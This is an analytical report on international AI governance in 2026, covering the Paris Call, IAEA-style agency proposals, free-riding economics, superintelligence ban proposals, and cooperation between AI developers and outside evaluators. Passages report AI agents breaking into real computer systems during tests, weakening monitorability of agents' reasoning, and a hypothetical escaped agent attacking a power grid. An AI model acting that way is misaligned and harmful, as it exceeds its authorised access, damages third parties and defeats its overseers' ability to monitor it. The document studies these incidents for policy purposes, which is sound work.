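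The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the Call's first signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also notes that the Call creates no agency or testing regime and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still welcomed it, but he had also attended the signing of the WAICO agreement, so the UN leadership has not chosen between the two groups.

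Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check a country's declared nuclear material against what they find, and the agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council. An AI agency would need a register of large data centres, a way to see what their processors were doing, and a body to report violations to. It would also have to deal with people copying trained models onto a few hard drives, a problem the IAEA doesn't have with uranium.

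The IAEA also took years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. The treaty that obliges most countries to accept full inspections entered into force only in 1970. An AI agency proposed today that took as long would start work in spring 2030 and might not have strong inspection rights until the 2040s.

Leaders from 31 countries discussed the next steps online on 28 October. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that Støre said afterwards the leaders had agreed governments could not ignore the warnings. Experts from interested countries will study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Calea Europeană (2026) reported that Romania's foreign minister offered to share expertise in thematic groups. The published accounts give no deadline for the experts'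 work.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical suggestion of the meeting. Interested countries would first run a trial of secure reporting for AI incidents, including near misses, and agree on a wider system once they knew what worked. He used aviation as his model. In the United States, pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A few countries could begin an AI trial with one form and one secure mailbox, but it would need similar protection, especially for accidents that never became public.

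Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said that a UN special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. However, the Finnish ministry summarised the summit only in very general terms, saying that AI should be human-centric and well governed and that countries should share its benefits more evenly.

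### The Paris Call

France brought companies into the agreement itself. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November with about 50 participants, many of them on video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

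Two published versions of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security list different governments and differ slightly in wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI. Both versions call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch one adds verification. Signatories of a voluntary text can easily fix such differences, but a court or an inspector would need to know which version applied.

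The first of the Call's three commitments is that governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository would help small states that cannot test models themselves. Estonia, for example, could compare two models' results before buying either, if somebody paid for the repository and kept it current.

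The second commitment is about responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut them down, including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because models can do damage before any customer is involved, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Governments recognise that their laws need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

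Signatories also commit to sharing information and warning one another early. They want to classify incidents the same way and to tell one another quickly about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Governments promise confidential channels for company employees to raise concerns without retaliation.

Much of the Paris Call's wording leaves signatories free to do little. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they decide for themselves when that is. On incident reporting, the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Such limits are CeSIA's main concern, and in September 2025 it helped organise an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things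 no AI system should be allowed to do. That deadline is less than a month away, and the Paris Call does not set any red lines.

In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that voluntary promises have not worked before and that the declaration has no regulators to follow it up. Martin-Bariteau did not object to the declaration's contents.

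Voluntary promises have a somewhat better record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their frontier models before the next summit, in February 2025. METR, an evaluation organisation, later counted 12 companies that had published one, including a few that joined the pledge after Seoul. The policies varied in quality, and in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledge by releasing a model without timely details of its safety tests. But because the companies had promised a specific document by a set date, anyone could see who had delivered. The Paris signatories could make their promises easier to check by setting a date for the repository and naming an office to run it.

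### Why countries leave the bill to others

Free-riding can stop a project even when every country would gain from it. Suppose eight countries can each pay 10 into a shared project, such as a public assessment of every new frontier model. Each payment gives a benefit of 3 to every country, including those that paid nothing. The table shows how much each country gains or loses.

| Countries that pay | Result for each payer | Result for each non-payer |
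|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 |
| 8 | 14 | none left |

Paying costs a country 10 and brings it back only 3, so it is 7 better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. If all eight pay, each gains 14, but a country that lets the other seven pay gains 21. If all eight finance ministries follow this reasoning, nobody pays and each country gains nothing.

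Laboratory experiments support part of this prediction. Players in games like this one usually contribute about half their money in the first round and much less by the last. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that contributions rose when players could fine those who gave little, even though fining others also cost them money. People are more generous than the example assumes, but many stop giving when others take advantage of them.

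The UN's scientific panel on AI serves every member state but relies on a few donors, which is consistent with free-riding. However, many of the countries that gave nothing are poor, so not all of them are free-riding.

Small clubs are one remedy. In the example, four countries that go ahead without the rest gain 2 each. Each would rather be an outsider and gain 12, but if one left, the other three would lose money and stop, and it would get nothing. A fifth member could leave without ending the project, which is why purely voluntary clubs tend to stay small. EFAI and LUMI are larger, but they can reserve computing time for their members.

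A club can attract more members by reserving some benefits for them. In the example, a reserved benefit worth more than 7 to each member would make paying worthwhile whatever the others did. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that this idea can work in practice. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it. Twenty-four countries signed at first, and every UN member eventually joined. In a 2015 model by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, small tariffs on outsiders could hold together a large group of countries that cut their carbon emissions, whereas groups without penalties achieved very little.

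A club for AI safety would be safer if it shared warnings about dangerous models with everyone. If it hid a warning from non-members, criminals could use the model in those countries and attack members from there. The club could reserve other benefits for members, such as training for testers, a vote on which models to test first, or a place in the queue for help after an attack.

Countries can also match one another's contributions. If all eight promise to pay only when the other seven do, a country that refuses cancels the project and gets nothing, rather than the 21 it could otherwise gain by refusing or the 14 it would gain if everyone paid. Even a weaker promise would help, since a country comes out ahead if its payment persuades three others to pay. American law has used this method since 2003 by capping the US share of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria at 33 per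 cent, so other donors have to give about two dollars for each American one. Because one refusal can stop a project that needs every country to pay, a matching agreement should probably take effect once most of the countries have pledged.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

None of these remedies would remove the largest obstacle, which is that most frontier models come from two countries that fear each other's AI. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to bind themselves while adversaries move ahead (bbc.bm, 2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain signed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed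 a similar text in Seoul in 2024.

The United States also objects to international AI governance in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the General Assembly voted on the members of its scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China has been more willing to work through international bodies, but it also founded one based in Shanghai. Brookings titled its briefing guide for a 23 July dialogue *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026).

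The United States and China have reached some agreements despite their rivalry. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise required inspections or made either side give up an advantage. That suggests starting with dangers that both governments want to avoid and can address without slowing their AI development, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

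A direct line for AI emergencies would be a similar step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still bitter enemies. An AI line would let one government tell another that an agent attacking the other's power grid had escaped from a company and was not acting on government orders. The other government might not believe this, but it could ask questions before retaliating.

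In the meantime, other countries can agree on incident forms, test methods and emergency contacts without the two rivals. But a treaty to limit the training of frontier models would achieve much less without the countries where most of that training happens.

### Competing clubs

Governments that cannot agree with everyone tend to form a group with whoever will join. WAICO, the two Calls and the American-led Pax Silica are such groups, though Pax Silica's organisers may object to members joining rival ones. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica, helped found WAICO and was among the first to sign the Finnish-Norwegian Call. For now, a medium-sized country can keep good relations with every side by joining several groups, but this would become difficult if WAICO and the Western groups adopted incompatible rules for the same model.

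Some of the overlap is harmless. Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list for the Paris Call were also among the first to sign the earlier Finnish-Norwegian text, which the Paris signatories mention as groundwork. Norway and Britain added their own agreement in November, and the Cabinet Office says it is also meant to make different countries' AI rules more compatible.

But officials have to attend each new forum. A ministry with four AI specialists that sends one of them to ten meetings a year loses about a fifth of that person's working time, if each meeting takes a week with preparation and travel. The larger risk is duplicated reporting. A developer might have to describe one accident to the EU, the Paris signatories and Singapore's pilot scheme, each with its own definition of a serious incident. Officials could then count one accident as three, or miss it because it fell just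 below every threshold.

The groups could avoid this without merging. The Paris signatories already want to classify incidents consistently and to use the existing international network of AI institutes to compare tests. If Singapore's pilot produced a good reporting form first, the others could adopt it. China's institutes could use the same form inside WAICO without joining a Western-led group, although they might not share the completed reports.

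### Countries with different things to lose

All the countries in the invented example benefit equally, which real countries never do. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a limit on training would cost its companies far more than Estonia's. Countries without AI companies worry more about who gets the benefits. The sponsors of the Finnish-Norwegian Call said that better oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI between countries, and the main message from Barbados included the same concern.

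Even countries that signed the same text want different things from it. Støre has spoken of an agency like the IAEA and Wong has spoken of sharing incident reports, while Romania's minister stressed disinformation, cyber threats and military uses. Canada signed the Paris Call within weeks of announcing a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which also signed. The Canadian government would lose money if strict rules hurt the company, which gives its negotiators a commercial interest to consider, though this doesn't show that Canada will weaken the rules.

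Lower fees can bring in a country that expects to benefit less. Suppose one of the eight countries gets only 1 from each payment of 10, while the others get 3. If all eight paid in full, it would receive 8 and lose 2, so it would have a good reason to refuse. If the others charged it 5, it would receive 7.5 and gain 2.5. The seven others would each gain 12.5, compared with 11 if it stayed out, so they would also benefit from charging it less, as long as they could stop other countries from pretending to benefit less.

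The ozone treaty did something similar on a large scale. Rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones replace the banned chemicals. They planned $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. For AI, the equivalent would be paying for testers, computing time and training in countries that agreed to common safety rules. The Finnish-Norwegian Call promises such countries access to expertise but does not specify who would pay. However, industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals banned by the ozone treaty, an advantage no AI agreement will have, because armed forces have no safe substitute for having better AI than their enemies.

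### Disagreement about timing

Agreement is also hard because governments, like forecasters, disagree about when AGI will arrive, and some do not expect it to be dangerous. President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "hoax", according to a headline in The Independent Singapore, while Støre compares AI executives to arms makers who are losing control. If one government expects AGI in a year and another expects it in thirty, the second will think the first is overreacting, while the first will object to spending more time on study.

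Short timelines also make free-riding harder to deter. In the eight-country example, suppose the project runs every year and the other countries stop paying for good once one cheats. The cheat gains 7 more in the first year (21 instead of 14), then loses 14 in every later year. If the project has ten years ahead of it, cheating leaves the country worse off. But if everyone expects AGI to transform the world next year, there may be no later years to punish the cheat, so governments that believe the shortest forecasts have the most reason to doubt their partners.

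Countries can get around part of this disagreement by agreeing now on what they will do if AI crosses a capability threshold. The Finnish and Norwegian proposal, for example, would convene states when that happens. A government that expects AGI in 2050 gives up little by signing, because it doesn't expect to act on the promise for decades, while one that expects AGI in 2028 gets a commitment it considers urgent. To be useful, the agreement would need to specify the capability, the institute that measures it and how many days leaders have to meet. It should also require members to take some action at the meeting, such as sharing what their own laboratories have found, because leaders could otherwise meet and decide nothing.

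### Should states prevent superintelligence instead?

Some researchers think governments are negotiating about the wrong thing. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, states should jointly prevent anyone from building one. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another of the world's most cited computer scientists, were among the first to sign.

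They argue first that preparation has limits. Printed medical records and unemployment payments help people through a disaster from which society can recover, but they would be useless against a system far more capable than any government and hostile or indifferent to people. A well-prepared country would then suffer as much as an unprepared one. Some preparations might also bring the danger closer. A middle-power project to build frontier AI adds another competitor, and governments that have spent billions on data centres will be reluctant to leave them idle.

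Smaller countries have a further reason to favour a ban. In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues at Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI modelled an unrestrained race between the superpowers. They concluded that a middle power could stay safe only if one superpower won without provoking a war, kept control of its AI, and then respected the sovereignty of countries it could easily dominate, all of which are outside the middle power's control. They want middle powers to start an agreement against superintelligence and press the superpowers to join.

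A ban might be enforceable for now because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Inspectors would monitor every group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take roughly five years to reach the training limit, so someone who hid that many could not quickly train a forbidden model. The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

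Supporters of a ban also dispute that the prisoner's dilemma applies. They argue that a country can get more fish by cheating on a fishing treaty, but would be destroyed along with everyone else if it secretly built a superintelligence it could not control. If leaders believed this, they would not want to cheat, and their main task would be to reassure one another that nobody was making a mistake.

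The strength of that argument depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax, or that the country's own engineers will solve the control problem in time, sees an enormous prize for finishing first and is much more tempted to cheat than under any ordinary treaty. The United States has so far declined to sign even the voluntary Paris Call, so a treaty with inspectors in American data centres looks very distant.

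Critics also doubt that the ban could last. Large numbers of chips are already in use around the world, and inspectors cannot detect a new training method that exists only in someone's head. The treaty proposal acknowledges that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist. If inspections failed, states might resort to sabotage or to bombing data centres, which could start the war they were trying to avoid. The inspectors and the governments behind them would also gain great power over computing worldwide. A long ban might also delay medical treatments that more capable AI could have found.

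A ban could leave most existing AI in use, preserving much of its medical value. Political will can also change quickly after an accident. Governments signed the ozone treaty two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, although scientists had warned about the chemicals since 1974. A government that wanted a ban after a similar shock would do better if it already had a draft treaty and trained inspectors.

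For most countries, preventing superintelligence and preparing for it conflict less than either side suggests. Both plans need shared tests and quick reporting, and the main disagreement is over building more frontier laboratories. A small state that will never own such a laboratory gives up almost nothing by supporting a prevention treaty, but it should keep its emergency plans in case the treaty fails.

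## Why is it hard for governments, universities and companies to work together?

Whether governments try to prevent superintelligence or prepare for it, their testers and emergency planners need information that only a few companies have. They also need researchers those companies also want to hire. This makes cooperation difficult even when everyone wants AI to be safe.

### Companies know most about their own models

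In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models. METR read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

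Examples withheld from the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access, because they saw the internal report but not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

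METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic decides what to withhold and also has a commercial interest in withholding it.

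Outside reviewers with access to a company's information can still disagree with its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government whose emergency plan depended on that threshold would have needed to know about the disagreement.

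Companies can also be unaware of what their models have done. In July Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

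Anthropic is now trying a closer arrangement, giving six METR employees desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

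*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not provide real oversight of Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close social ties to AI company staff. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

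The financial objection is weaker, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and could probably pay for its own model use. The lack of legal power is more serious, because Anthropic chose its evaluator and could choose another. For now, an outside government learns what METR learns only as long as Anthropic keeps cooperating.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on company employees to explain what they are looking at. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

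Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave only one reason for the firing, verbally and without details: how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Korbak believes the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni thought the company was suggesting a leak of its intellectual property and denied it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers' letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

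OpenAI said an investigation found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

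The three researchers fear that their former colleagues will now speak less freely. That is plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. The companies that signed the Paris Call have endorsed confidential channels for raising concerns, but an employee asked to brief an evaluator needs more specific guidance. Developers could write down what evaluators may see and name a manager who decides unclear cases within a day. METR has also proposed that developers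 let it interview staff in private.

### Computing power and pay

Universities could check companies' claims more easily if they had similar equipment. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in 2024. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth could use Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models.

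Academics mostly study small models or open-weight ones. They can learn a lot from these, but they need a developer's help to test whether a safety method still works on a frontier model.

Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025. It has 5,448 processors, about half a per cent of the number OpenAI expected to have by the end of that year. One team using the whole machine could repeat the training of the Swiss model Apertus in about 46 days, but many projects share it.

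The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives academics computing time, data and access to models, using contributions from government agencies and companies. Nvidia promised $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot helps researchers who would otherwise have almost none of these resources, but it doesn't provide enough computing power to train a frontier model.

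The gap in pay may be harder to close. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a PhD programme, about $250 million over four years. A senior computer science professor at an American research university might earn $200,000 to $300,000 a year. Deitke's offer was extreme, but researchers had been leaving universities long before it. Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that students founded fewer AI start-ups after AI professors left their universities.

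Governments can recruit some AI experts without matching the highest offers. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. It offers them substantial computing power and priority access to leading models, and its unusual structure lets it work more like a start-up. Universities can rarely offer that access. Some instead let professors work part-time for a company, which keeps them teaching but gives them a second employer.

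### Does company money influence academics?

In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This finding doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

The best evidence on whether funding affects a study's conclusions comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. There is no comparable evidence for AI, where researchers have looked more at which subjects get studied. Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that companies' AI research covered a narrower range of topics than universities' and focused on methods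 that need a lot of data and computing power. If universities depend on companies' computers, they may come to favour the same methods, even when nobody asks them to.

A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election shows that a company can influence research despite careful safeguards. Meta did not pay the outside academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what they published. But Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics could study only what Meta made available. In 2024 other researchers pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed during one of the experiments, which might have affected the result.

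The Health Effects Institute in Boston has a better safeguard because the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers both fund it, usually in equal parts. It has studied air pollution since 1980. In the 1990s, industry groups challenged two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the findings, which supported stricter regulation. Carmakers continued to fund the institute.

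An AI research fund could copy this by making companies pay into a common pot and giving them no say in which projects it funds. It should also publish what each company gave, which New Nordics AI has not done for Google and Microsoft. Neither rule would solve the problem Wagner described, because researchers would still need a company's permission to study its models.

### When a safety agreement breaks competition law

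In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for a liquid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the agreement assured each of them that the others would not compete by using it. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the agreement.

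Many people want AI companies to make agreements about safety too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers in September 2026 to slow down voluntarily, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Supporting a slowdown publicly is different from making an agreement, but if those companies met and agreed on a date before which none would release a stronger model, customers could argue that they had conspired to limit supply.

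In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. An engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that nobody can justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement by saying that racing makes their models dangerous.

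EU law is somewhat more open to agreements that restrict competition. They can be lawful if they bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave enough competition. The companies have to prove all this themselves, and they can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they get it wrong.

The table applies these rules to four agreements that AI developers might make.

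| Agreement between developers | Likely risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a way around safeguards | Low | Share only technical details, not prices or release plans |
| Pay jointly for a safety test | Low to moderate | Publish the test and let other companies use it |
| Refuse to release a model that fails the test | Moderate to high | Let each company decide for itself, or have a government set the rule |
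| Delay all new models until an agreed date | High | A law or government order |

Companies already cooperate in ways that are less likely to break competition law. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. American competition authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Congress exempted such sharing in 2015, but let the exemption lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily.

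Joint research also has some protection under competition law. A 1984 American law requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the authorities. The EU exempts many research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 per cent, though the largest AI developers might exceed that.

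None of this clearly covers an agreement to slow AI development. In December 2024, the American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but private customers could sue whatever it answers. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because American courts protect joint requests to the government.

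A stronger remedy is the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. The government could try using the act for AI, but the attorney general would first have to find that no agreement less restrictive of competition would achieve the same purpose.

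### Grants, laws and models on different calendars

The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add such rules during the negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024, and the rules for those models began to apply a year later.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. Its public releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were about three months apart. The table compares the training pace with three slower processes. Developers trained new models less often when the EU was writing its law, so the last row applies today's training pace to a process of that length.

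| Process | Days | Models one developer could finish meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's research | 77 | about 2 |
| First Alignment Project grants, from opening to award | 205 | about 5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 1,198 | about 29 |

If a team applies for a grant to study one AI model, that model will probably be old by the time the team publishes. This matters less for mathematical work or for methods that apply to many models, so slow grants suit those better.

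Funders can move faster. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology executive Patrick Collison started Fast Grants, which aimed to decide on Covid-19 research proposals within 48 hours and gave out more than $50 million. Its reviewers worked from short applications and accepted a higher risk of funding weak projects. That is sensible for small grants in an emergency but harder to defend when a government gives a team £1 million.

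Lawmakers can save time by leaving technical details out of the law. The AI Act lets the Commission change the amount of training compute above which a model faces stricter rules. Independent experts wrote the accompanying Code of Practice in about nine months, after consulting companies and others. A government order is faster still, but officials may not have time to foresee its side effects, as happened with the order against Fable.

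### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute has brought all three sectors into one research fund, the Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The fund pays for research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its supporters include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million, roughly a fifth.

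Applicants had six weeks to send in a short proposal. Results of this first stage were due on 17 September, a week after the deadline, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Successful applicants then developed a full proposal with help from an assigned research sponsor. According to fundsforNGOs, an independent panel reviewed the final applications, and each funder scored them by its own criteria.

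*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications for alignment research grants. Fewer than one applicant in thirteen received a grant. The first 60 projects are in eight countries and range from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science. One belongs to LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, which is working on a "Scientist AI". Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

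The fund reduces several of the obstacles. It can give academics cloud computing, credits for commercial models and advice from the institute's researchers. Since no single company provides most of the money, a researcher whose results embarrass OpenAI can turn to other funders. But letting each funder score applications by its own criteria gives companies some influence over which subjects get studied, so the Health Effects Institute's method would be safer. The grants also don't require any developer to give researchers access to its unreleased models.

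It is too early to judge the research, because the funders announced the first grants less than ten months ago. So far the project has shown that governments, rival companies and charities can agree on a list of projects within seven months and pay for them together. A better test will be whether developers adopt any of the methods, particularly ones that cost money or delay a release.

The project's future is also unclear. When the government announced the first grants, it said a second round would follow, and Griffin expected it to open in summer 2026. The AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university cannot easily hire a researcher for five years using a fund that may not be renewed. The first round was also modest, equal to about seven months of Deitke's reported pay at Meta.

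### What money can fix, and what needs law

Money can help most with the shortage of computing power. Another supercomputer like Isambard-AI would cost a few hundred million pounds, which a large country or a group of smaller ones could afford. Better salaries would help public institutes and universities keep some of their researchers, though not those who get offers of tens of millions from companies. Public money could also make evaluators and academics less dependent on AI developers, and pay for enough reviewers to decide on grants within weeks.

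METR could not publish the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and more money would not have changed that. A law would have to give approved evaluators a right to see specified information and let an independent official settle disputes over redactions. The official could let METR show the evidence confidentially to other governments' testing institutes. Employees also need legal protection when they speak to those evaluators. If competitors agree to slow down, only governments can shield their agreement from antitrust law. A small state could hardly enforce such laws against a foreign developer, so it would do better to push for them through a larger group, such as the EU.

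Competition authorities could reduce the legal uncertainty without new legislation. Those in Washington and Brussels could publish examples of safety agreements that they would not challenge, as the American authorities did for cyber threats in 2014.
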